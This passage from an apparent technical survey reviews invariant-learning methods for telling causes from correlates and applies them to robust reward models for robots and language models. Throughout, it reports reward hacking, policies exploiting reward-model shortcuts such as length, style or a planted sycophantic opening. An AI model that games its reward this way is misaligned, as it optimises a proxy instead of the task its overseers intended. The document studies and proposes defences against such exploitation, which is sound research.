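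$$S(j) = \ln p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \ln p_t^+$$

For example, if the plus sign has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 after steps 1, 2 and 3, the probability that the first error is at step 3 is $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7$, or about 0.50. This is more likely than a first error at step 1 (0.10) or step 2 (0.18), or no error (0.22). The full method judges several solutions together and trains a process reward model to find the error positions that score highest. It uses neither human labels nor known answers.

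The researchers compared this reward model with one that had the same architecture and training solutions but learned from human step labels. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the human-labelled reward, the policy collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. With the unsupervised reward, training finished without signs of exploitation, and the policy scored 82.9% on a standard test, compared with 80.1% for a policy rewarded only for correct final answers. Policies trained from a general-purpose model of the same size eventually exploited both rewards.

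Both reward models started from the same pretrained features, so the difference came from the labels and how the reward models learned from them. Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully explained this difference. Cheng and colleagues successfully trained the same mathematics model using the same human labels with a different reward model, so the early collapse may also depend on details of the human-labelled reward model.

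## Can invariant learning tell causes from correlates?

Invariant learning can tell causes from correlates if the data come from several sources in which the causes behave the same but the correlates behave differently. Many of the tests and remedies described so far need someone to intervene, for example by closing a drawer or rephrasing a solution. With invariant learning, researchers look for similar information in existing differences between data sources, such as two operators or two laboratories. They call each source an environment.

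Invariant learning relies on the fact that an outcome still depends on its direct causes in the same way when something else in the system changes. A correlate's link to the outcome often runs through the part that changed, so that link can break. After the hotel switched to an unscented spray, scrubbing still cleaned the rooms, but scent no longer showed which ones were clean.

### Testing every set of features

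Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this property into a procedure called invariant causal prediction:

1. Take every possible set of features, including the empty set, and test whether its relation to the outcome is the same in all environments.
2. Discard the sets that fail.
3. Return the features that appear in every remaining set.

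For a numerical outcome, one version of the test fits a single regression to all the data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

In the wiping example, the robot wiped in 60% of the training episodes and held the rag in 90% of those. Suppose a second operator also makes the robot wipe in 60% of episodes, but with the rag in only 50% of those. With either operator, the robot holds the rag in 25% of the episodes where it doesn't wipe.

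| Features in the set | Success rate, first operator | Success rate, second operator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% of all episodes | 30% | Rejected |
| Motion | 90% when the robot wipes | 50% | Rejected |
| Rag | 84% when it holds the rag | 75% | Rejected |
| Motion and rag | 100% with both, otherwise 0% | 100% with both, otherwise 0% | Kept |

Only one set passes, so the procedure returns motion and rag. If the second operator had also used the rag in 90% of the wiping episodes, all four sets would have passed. They have no feature in common, so the procedure would have returned nothing.

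The test also needs enough episodes. With ten wiping episodes from each operator, nine successes against five would be weak evidence of a difference (p = 0.14 on Fisher's exact test), while 90 against 50 with 100 episodes from each would be strong evidence.

The third step makes the procedure cautious. Let $S^*$ be the true set of direct causes, $\hat S$ the features returned, and $\alpha$ the largest probability with which the test rejects a set that is in fact invariant. The true set survives with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and whenever it survives, every feature returned must belong to it. Therefore

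$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This limits false causes but allows the procedure to miss real ones. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) shows that, under two conditions on the environments, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes and nothing that the outcome influences. The procedure can't simply return any set that passes, because a passing set can include an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the table, alongside the direct causes.

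For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the procedure finds all the direct causes if, for each feature, some environment changes that feature alone. A single extra environment is also enough if it changes the random variation in every feature. The analyst doesn't need to know which features changed. However, the changes must not alter how the outcome responds to its causes, and in the basic version no hidden variable may influence both the outcome and its causes.

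The procedure also needs a list of meaningful features. With 30 features, there are more than a billion sets to test. A camera image or a hidden state has far more than 30 entries, and perhaps no single entry records the rag. De Haan and colleagues' method of masking features had the same problem.

### Learning an invariant representation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a method for such inputs. A network $\Phi$ turns the input into a representation, and a last layer $w$ turns that into a prediction. If $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) solves

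$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

The constraint says that the same last layer must be the best possible one in every environment. This is a bilevel problem, because checking the constraint means solving another minimisation for each environment, and it is too hard to solve directly for a large network. In the practical version, $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself and the last layer only multiplies it by 1. A penalty with strength $\lambda$ then measures how much the loss in each environment would change if that multiplier moved:

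$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

The multiplier scales the reward up or down. Suppose a reward model uses only the motion and gives 0.7 for wiping, the average of the two operators' success rates, and the loss is half the squared error. With the first operator, 0.7 is too low, so raising the multiplier would reduce the loss, and the slope of the loss is $0.6 \times 0.7 \times (0.7 - 0.9) = -0.084$. With the second operator, 0.7 is too high and the slope is +0.084. Both slopes add to the penalty. A reward of 1 for wiping with the rag and 0 otherwise has a slope of zero with both operators, so it has no penalty. But if both operators had used the rag 90% of the time, a reward of 0.9 for the motion alone would also have had no penalty.

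Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The network had to predict a label based on whether the digit was below five, but the researchers reversed the label in 25% of images, so the digit predicted it with 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training on the pooled data reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, not far below the 73.0% test accuracy of a network that saw only grey images.

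That result is partly due to how the team chose its settings. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the team chose them for IRM partly by accuracy in the test environment. Designers of a reward model usually can't do this, because their test environment is the behaviour of a policy they have not trained yet.

### How many environments are enough?

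Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied data in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and $d$ others have a relation that varies between environments. When the input is a linear mixture of these features and the representation is also linear, IRM's optimal solution is the correct predictor only if there are more than $d$ environments, even with unlimited data from each. With $d$ or fewer, some predictor that uses the varying features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training loss than the correct one, so IRM selects it.

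Colored MNIST has a single misleading feature. Kamath and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of it, any two different environments are enough to identify the truly invariant predictors. Robot recordings, by contrast, may differ in lighting, camera position, table height, speed and the operator's habits. With 50 such features, the linear result would require 51 environments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues found a more serious problem for nonlinear networks. They constructed a predictor that ignores the misleading features on inputs close to the training environments and uses them everywhere else. Very few training examples fall outside the region where it ignores them, so the penalty is tiny. In an environment far enough from the training data, this predictor behaves like an ordinarily trained one, and if the misleading correlations reverse there, it is wrong almost every time. Training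 environments that covered the whole range of later conditions would rule it out, but the researchers expect ordinary training to do well in that case too.

The proof shows that such a predictor exists but does not show that training will find it. The gap still matters more for a reward model than for an image classifier, because an optimised policy tends to move into the region where the penalty has little influence.

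### When the penalty accepts a correlate

The practical penalty is also weaker than the condition it replaces. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, with labels of −1 and 1. The digit disagreed with the label in 10% of cases in every environment. The colour disagreed with it in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training environments and in 90% in the test environment. The table shows half the mean squared error, so a predictor that always answered 0 would score 0.5.

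| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Truly invariant (digit only) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Lowest training loss with zero penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The predictor that satisfied the penalty perfectly did worse in the test than one trained the ordinary way, because it relied more on colour. When the digit and the colour both pointed to a label of 1, the true average label was 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other, and the predictor's output was 0.96. When the digit pointed to 1 and the colour to −1, the true averages were 0.38 and 0.50, and its output was 0.29. The first output was slightly too high and the second too low, and these errors cancelled out, so scaling the outputs up or down would not have reduced the overall error in either environment. True invariance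 would have required each output to be right in both environments. More training environments would not have helped as long as colour disagreed with the label in less than 28% of cases in each.

When the team trained real networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRM and ordinary training did about equally badly. Sampling error is another problem. In another example, changing the proportions by half a percentage point or less left the constant answer 0 as the only predictor with exactly zero penalty. The penalty must therefore be weak enough to tolerate noise, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose its strength.

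### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with IRM and seven other methods on seven image datasets. They gave each method the same number of attempts to find good settings and trained 45,900 networks. With a modern network and randomly altered training images, ordinary training matched or beat the best earlier results. On PACS, which tests whether a network can recognise objects in a style of picture it hasn't seen, such as sketches, ordinary training averaged 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result. They recommend that every method come with a rule for choosing its settings, because differences in tuning can look like differences between methods.

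Later work has partly revised this, though not for IRM. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that Fish and Fishr, two methods that align training gradients between environments, beat ordinary training on the harder datasets, while IRM does poorly on real images. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average accuracy on PACS of 81.1% for IRM, 83.8% for ordinary training and 86.4% for SAGM, a newer method.

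Most of these datasets vary how images look across environments but don't reverse a shortcut. When researchers reverse one, IRM has a clearer advantage. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes tests on three text datasets, each with shortcuts created in three ways. With the shortcut reversed, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), IRM helps the group of examples with the lowest accuracy more as the training environments become more diverse.

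The tests with reversed shortcuts are closer to what happens to a reward model, because a policy that exploits a correlate breaks the correlate's relation to success. These tests suggest that IRM is worth trying when designers have environments in which the suspected shortcut clearly varies, but they don't justify using it as a general replacement for ordinary training.

### Extending invariance to sequences of decisions

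A robot's features affect later rewards as well as the present one. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to this setting. A Markov decision process (MDP) is reinforcement learning's formal model of a sequence of states, actions and rewards. In a block MDP, the agent sees observations instead of the true state, but each observation determines the state. The environments share states, dynamics and reward, and differ only in how the state appears, for example in the camera angle or the wallpaper.

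To predict future rewards, a representation must include the causes of the reward, the causes of those causes, and so on. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the present reward, but their speeds determine how the position and angle change. The linear version of the method therefore applies invariant causal prediction repeatedly. In the wiping task, it might first find that the reward depends on the stain. It would then find that the stain's next state depends on the motion and the rag, and then that the rag's next state depends on the gripper. It stops when it finds no new features. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting set of features keeps all the information needed to predict rewards, which is a form of the bisimulation described earlier.

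For images, they trained a network with two codes, one shared by all environments and one specific to each. A decoder predicts the next image from both codes, and the reward predictor uses only the shared one. A separate classifier learns to identify the environment from the shared code, and the encoder learns to prevent this.

After training on a simulated running robot against two background colours, the method predicted the robot's movements against new colours better than a model trained on the pooled data. IRM was hard to tune on this task. In another test, the researchers gave the agent extra inputs that copied the state, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test environment. They also added noise to the real state, which made the agent more likely to rely on the copies. The method lost much less performance in the test environment than ordinary reinforcement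 learning or IRM did.

These experiments used the simulator's own reward, so they are only indirect evidence about learned rewards. The classifier could also do harm if the environments differ in behaviour as well as appearance. In the wiping example, the second operator used the rag less often, so a code that records the rag helps to identify the operator. Training the encoder to remove information about the operator would then lead it to discard information about the rag. Arjovsky and colleagues object for the same reason to methods that force features to have the same distribution in every environment, since a true cause can be more common in one environment than in another.

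Other researchers have applied invariance to different parts of reinforcement learning. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes penalties that make a network's estimates of future reward equally consistent in all environments, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* mentions a similar approach to imitation learning.

### Can successive policies serve as environments?

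Arjovsky and colleagues suggest treating episodes of reinforcement learning as environments, though they did not try it. We can learn little about how features relate to success from one episode with one outcome, so grouping episodes by the policy that produced them would be more practical.

This should work in favourable conditions. A new policy changes how often the robot wipes and fetches the rag, but not how a rag removes a stain. Suppose the first policy imitates the first operator and uses the rag in 90% of wiping episodes, while a later one has begun to exploit the motion reward and uses it in only 50%. This early exploitation provides the second environment that the designers lacked. They still need someone to check the tables and label the new episodes, and they need to record which policy produced each episode, because pooled data would show only that 70% of wipes succeed.

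Poorly chosen data or labels can undermine this test. Peters and colleagues allow researchers to divide data by anything that precedes the outcome, such as the round of training, but not by the outcome or its effects. If engineers keep only successful episodes, every remaining wipe led to a clean table under both policies, so the test can no longer reject motion as a cause. Labels from the current reward model can also cause problems. If that model scores only motion, then motion causes the label, and an invariance test will confirm it.

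True causes can also fail the test. If labellers become stricter as the policy improves, the same behaviour gets different labels in different rounds. If a later policy grips the rag less firmly and the features don't record grip, success with motion and rag may fall from 100% to 80%, and the test would reject every set in the table. Successive policies may also be too similar, and a few similar checkpoints are unlikely to provide as many different environments as Rosenfeld and colleagues found necessary.

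### Elapsed time passes the test

Progress rewards are the hardest case, because elapsed time predicts progress in every set of successful demonstrations. An invariance test can reject some versions of this shortcut. If one operator takes 10 seconds to wipe a table and another takes 20, a frame at 5 seconds has a progress label of 0.5 in the first recording and 0.25 in the second. Elapsed seconds therefore relate to the label differently in the two environments, so they fail the test.

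The fraction of the recording that has elapsed remains predictive across environments. If the labels are time labels, it equals the label by definition. If people label the state of the table instead, it still fits well, because in a smooth demonstration the table is about half clean halfway through. Adding more kitchens, robots and operators doesn't change this as long as every recording shows steady success. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments don't vary the right factors.

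Designers would need an environment in which progress does not rise steadily with time, such as recordings with stalls, dropped objects and failed attempts. If the table is half clean halfway through smooth recordings but only 30% clean halfway through these, elapsed time fails the test, while the state of the table passes as long as the labels describe that state.

With time labels, the same recordings would give the opposite result. Suppose the robot needs 10 seconds to wipe the table at a steady pace. The half-clean table appears after 5 seconds and gets a label of 0.5. If the robot first stands still for 10 seconds, the half-clean table appears after 15 of 20 seconds and gets 0.75. The same table state now has a different label, but elapsed time still predicts the label perfectly, so an invariance test would reject the state of the table and keep elapsed time.

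## What have reward models trained for invariance achieved?

Reward models trained for invariance have usually judged unfamiliar examples more accurately than ordinary reward models, and several have led to better policies. But most tests involved shortcuts the researchers already knew about, and the methods rely on strong assumptions about how those shortcuts relate to the true reward.

### Demonstrators as environments

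Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be likely. If the demonstrations come from several people, the reward can reflect their individual habits as well as their shared goal. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) therefore treat each demonstrator as an environment and add the penalty from invariant risk minimisation. They assume that all the demonstrators do the task well and differ only in preferences irrelevant to the task.

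Let $\phi(\xi)$ be the learned features of a whole execution $\xi$, and let its reward $r(\xi)$ be their sum. The model gives each execution a probability $p(\xi)$ proportional to $e^{r(\xi)}$. If $D_e$ is the set of recordings from demonstrator $e$, training minimises

$$\sum_e \Big[ -\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim D_e}[\log p(\xi)] + \lambda\, \big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim D_e}[\phi(\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}[\phi(\xi)] \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

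The first term makes the recordings likely. The second penalises features whose average in one person's recordings differs from their average under the model. (The paper's formula adds the penalty to a quantity that training maximises, which would encourage such differences. The version here follows the stated aim.)

Suppose a robot can reach a table only from the left or the right, and one demonstrator always goes left while the other always goes right. If the reward is 1 for reaching the table plus 1 for going left, treated as a single feature, the model goes left 73% of the time and earns 1.73 on average. The demonstrators earn 2 and 1, so their penalties are 0.07 and 0.53. A reward of 1 for reaching the table by either route has no penalty.

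Ovinnikov and colleagues applied the same idea to adversarial methods for simulated robots. These methods train a network to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's behaviour and use the network's output as the reward. They froze the finished reward, changed the physics of the simulator and trained a policy from scratch. The table shows the true reward of these policies after random changes to the robots' body mass. The rewards came from AIRL, an existing adversarial method, on four of the five tasks.

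| Task | Demonstrator | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,565 | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,341 | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,774 | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

With two other adversarial methods, the invariance penalty had the highest average on all five tasks.

These tests optimised policies fully and measured true reward, but they provide little evidence about shortcuts. The varied demonstrations came from trained policies with random noise added to some actions, so the demonstrators had no distinct preferences for the reward model to learn. The smoothness penalty, which ignores who made each demonstration, accounted for most of the improvement on three of the four tasks in the table. The researchers also used each task's results to choose the strength of its invariance penalty,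 which designers could not do without the true reward.

### Swapping answers between prompts

Researchers working on language reward models have mostly created new variation instead of looking for existing environments. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) distinguish how well an answer serves its prompt from artifacts, their term for features a reader can see without knowing the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening. For each comparison, they draw two others at random and pair up the six answers under the original prompt. An answer written for that prompt beats one written for another, and two answers written for other prompts tie. Each original comparison therefore yields 14 new ones, eight with a winner and six ties. They then train on the subset that an ordinary reward model judges badly.

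Suppose bold type appears in 60% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. In the eight new pairs with a winner, it appears on average in 40% of the winners and 40% of the losers, so it no longer helps predict the label. Liu and colleagues argue that this removes any causal link from artifacts to labels. But swapping only makes the shortcut less useful and doesn't rule it out, because the original comparisons are still in the training data. A reward model could check whether both answers are on topic and, if they are, prefer the one with bold type. That rule fits the new pairs perfectly and the old ones as well as before.

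Swapping raised accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with known right answers, from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Swapping also improved best-of-n selection, in which a policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With 64 answers, the reward model trained with swapping picked answers that beat GPT-4's in 62.8% of comparisons after a correction for length, compared with 40.5% for the ordinary reward model. Its picks were also about 40% shorter than the ordinary model's.

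The policies' length-corrected win rate also rose, from 33.5% to 52.5%. They were trained with DPO, which trains a policy directly on pairs of answers that the reward model has ranked. However, the pairs came from the starting policy, so the new policy could not find errors in the reward by generating new answers as it changed.

The researchers also added a stock opening to a tenth of the preferred answers. In best-of-n selection, the reward model trained with swaps favoured answers with that opening less than the ordinary one did. Swapping achieved this without any information about the opening, which is an advantage over methods that need a list of shortcuts. But swapping can't remove a shortcut that depends on the prompt, such as agreement with the user's opinion, because an answer that agrees with one user may have nothing to do with another user's question.

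### Penalising named shortcuts

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from a stricter definition. A reward is counterfactually invariant to length if it would stay the same had the answer been longer or shorter, with everything that length doesn't affect unchanged. Such pairs of answers are hard to produce, so the method enforces a weaker condition, that rewards have the same distribution at every length. It sorts answers into $M$ bins by length and minimises

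$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \sum_{m, m' \in [M]} \text{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are. A second, conditional version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

The researchers tested the method on sycophancy by adding "Yes, you are right." to the start of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this share to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.8%.

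The planted correlation may explain why the conditional version did better. A perfect reward, which gave 1 to every preferred answer and 0 to every rejected one, would average 0.8 for answers with the phrase and 0.2 for answers without it. The unconditional penalty would therefore push training away from this reward. The conditional penalty would be zero for it, because every preferred answer gets 1 with or without the phrase.

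The conditional penalty was not always better than the unconditional one. In a test on film reviews, Wang and colleagues arranged the training data so that positive reviews always involved a particular concept, such as music. The conditional penalty reduced the concept's influence most, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept averaged 58%, compared with 74% for the ordinary reward model and 88% for the unconditional penalty. On hypothetical decisions about people of different ages, races and genders, a discrimination score fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and to 0.058 with the unconditional one. In every test, the researchers specified which factor the method should remove.

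Ye and colleagues developed PRISM to handle several named shortcuts at once. It counts an answer's length and the variety of its vocabulary, and has a language model rate traits such as sycophancy. The theory behind it concerns group-invariant kernels, measures of similarity that stay the same under a set of reversible transformations. The researchers treat lengthening an answer or changing its tone as such a transformation, although this fits the mathematics only loosely. In practice, PRISM works with the measured traits. If $\Phi_j(y)$ is the value of trait $j$ for answer $y$, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers, the loss for a comparison is

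$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \text{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2, \qquad K = \sum_j \alpha_j\, e^{-(\Phi_j(y_w) - \Phi_j(y_l))^2 / \omega_j^2}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1. $K$ is close to 1 when the two answers have similar traits, so training requires a larger reward gap for such pairs. The last term penalises any correlation between reward and trait across a batch of answers.

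PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of answers. Its average accuracy was 71.0%, slightly higher than that of 12 other reward models. But on the hardest comparisons, where style favours the wrong answer, its accuracy was 46.9%, which is worse than guessing and lower than that of five of the others. So removing the average correlation with a few traits did not prevent style from misleading the reward model.

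On RewardBench, PRISM scored 87.8%. A reward model trained with the text-prediction loss from the section on language models scored 87.0%, and its designers didn't need to name any shortcuts. The two models may differ in training data, so this small gap doesn't establish which method is better. PRISM improved the policies' win rates in best-of-8 selection and DPO, but the researchers did not report a test with reinforcement learning.

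### Splitting the hidden state

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming shortcuts. Their method, CausalRM, converts a language model's final hidden state $h$ into two codes, $z^c$ for causes and $z^n$ for everything else. A linear layer computes the reward from $z^c$ alone. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \lVert h - d(z^c, z^n) \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 L_{\text{KL}}^c + \lambda_3 L_{\text{KL}}^n - \lambda_4 L_{\text{adv}}$$

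The second term requires a decoder $d$ to reconstruct the hidden state from both codes together. The two KL terms limit how much information each code can carry. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of an adversary trained to predict people's preferences from $z^n$. The adversary learns to reduce this loss while the encoder learns to increase it, which removes information about preferences from $z^n$.

It's not obvious why this should separate causes from correlates. If preferred answers are usually longer, length helps predict preferences, so the adversary pushes information about length out of $z^n$. The reconstruction term then favours keeping that information in $z^c$, where the reward can use it. The losses distinguish features that predict the label from features that don't, and a good shortcut predicts the label. Yang and colleagues prove that the true causes can be recovered, but the proof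 requires shortcuts that vary between environments and a code that is independent of the environment. The training loss doesn't use environments or enforce that independence.

The method nevertheless did well in tests. The researchers added a stock opening to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected answers in the training data, then added it at random to the test answers. An ordinary reward model's accuracy was 11.4 percentage points lower than after training on unaltered data, while CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower, at 70.6%. Removing the adversary lowered CausalRM's accuracy to 67.3%, and removing the limits on information in the two codes lowered it to 46.0%. Its robustness therefore seems to depend heavily on those limits, which may discourage the reward model from using extra cues.

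The team also tested whether rewards respond to correctness, their intended cause. They replaced the final answer in correct mathematical solutions with a wrong one and left the rest alone. CausalRM's reward fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the ordinary reward model. The results were similar when they corrected wrong answers. This test complements tests of length or style, because a model that gave every response the same reward would pass those.

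CausalRM was also tested in full policy optimisation with PPO. On five unfamiliar sets of mathematical problems, average accuracy was 80.0% for the starting policy, 83.1% after training on an ordinary reward and 89.6% after training on CausalRM's. CausalRM's reward and true accuracy kept rising together during training, while true accuracy declined to varying degrees with the other reward models. InfoRM, which limits information but uses a single code, did worst at 49.9%, and its policy often failed to give the final answer in the required format.

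This is the best evidence here about shortcuts that nobody had named. The researchers could check every final answer, so they would have seen any shortcut that raised the reward while lowering accuracy. But the policies trained for only one pass through the data, and longer optimisation might have led to shortcuts that did not appear in this run.

### Rewriting answers along their causes

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces Crome, a method that identifies the causes of answer quality instead of the shortcuts. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a given question, such as accuracy or conciseness, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also pairs answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, much as RRM does.

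Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.3 percentage points, with gains of up to 12.4 on safety and 7.1 on reasoning. It also improved best-of-n selection and policies trained with DPO. Some of the best-of-n gains came from selecting among many answers, where rare shortcuts are more likely to appear, so the tests may have included shortcuts the designers had not anticipated, though the researchers did not identify any.

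The rewrites are only approximate interventions. In one of the paper's examples, the more accurate answer about global warming is also longer, so the pair links accuracy with length. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that other traits may change along with the intended one, and they rely on the ties to correct for this. In the drawer experiments, by contrast, re-rendering could close one drawer and leave everything else unchanged. Crome also depends on the language model's judgement of what matters. If that model treats confident wording as a sign of accuracy, the reward model will learn the same mistake from the rewritten answers.

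### What designers need to know in advance

The five methods for language models differ in what designers have to provide and in how hard their tests pushed the reward.

| Method | Extra knowledge required | Strongest optimisation tested |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | None about particular shortcuts | Best-of-64 and DPO |
| Causal Reward Modeling | A measured shortcut | Reinforcement learning |
| PRISM | Several measured shortcuts | Best-of-8 and DPO |
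| CausalRM | None about particular shortcuts | Reinforcement learning |
| Crome | A list of causes for each question | Best-of-n and DPO |

*Causal Reward Modeling* here means the method of Wang and colleagues. It is the only one of the five whose designers trained a reward model on data with a planted shortcut and then used that model to train policies by reinforcement learning. They also specified the shortcut for the method. CausalRM's designers used the planted opening only to test ranking accuracy, and used ordinary preference data for reinforcement learning.

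A feature named as a shortcut, such as length, may also have a legitimate effect on quality. A proof with a missing step is worse than a longer proof that includes it, and someone who asks for a detailed plan doesn't want one sentence. Penalising all dependence on length would discourage the reward model from favouring the longer answer in these cases. PRISM even penalises correlation between reward and rated helpfulness, although helpfulness is much of what people want from an answer. RRM is less restrictive in this respect because it allows the value of length to depend on the prompt.

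Invariance training also can't make up for information the encoder lacks. In the wiping example, where the features recorded the motion but not the rag or the stain, penalizing any dependence on motion would leave a constant reward. That reward would be hard to exploit, but a policy couldn't learn from it. CausalRM's reconstruction term doesn't solve this, because it reconstructs the hidden state and not the original text. But CausalRM fine-tunes the whole language model, so training on the labels could restore a missing feature.

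### From language to temporal prediction

None of these six studies tested features trained to predict video frames or physical dynamics. Ovinnikov and colleagues used simulated locomotion tasks without an encoder trained this way. The other five started from language models, whose hidden states are predictive features, and their results show that invariance training can help a reward model built on next-token features. None of the five compared these features with features learned in another way, so they do not show whether predictive training made the shortcuts worse.

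Some of the methods would need changes before they could help with robot rewards. Swapping is similar to ReWiND's use of mismatched instructions, but instructions drawn at random are usually easy to reject. In the drawer experiments, Robometer could rule out an unrelated task and still confuse the two drawers, so useful swaps would have to change only the object.

Penalizing a reward's dependence on elapsed time would cause a different problem. If rewards had to have the same distribution at every point in a successful recording, a clean table at the end could score no higher on average than a dirty one at the start. The conditional version of the penalty could instead compare moments at which people had judged the table equally clean. Like the invariance tests in the previous section, it would separate time from progress only if the recordings contained pauses and the labels described the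 table.
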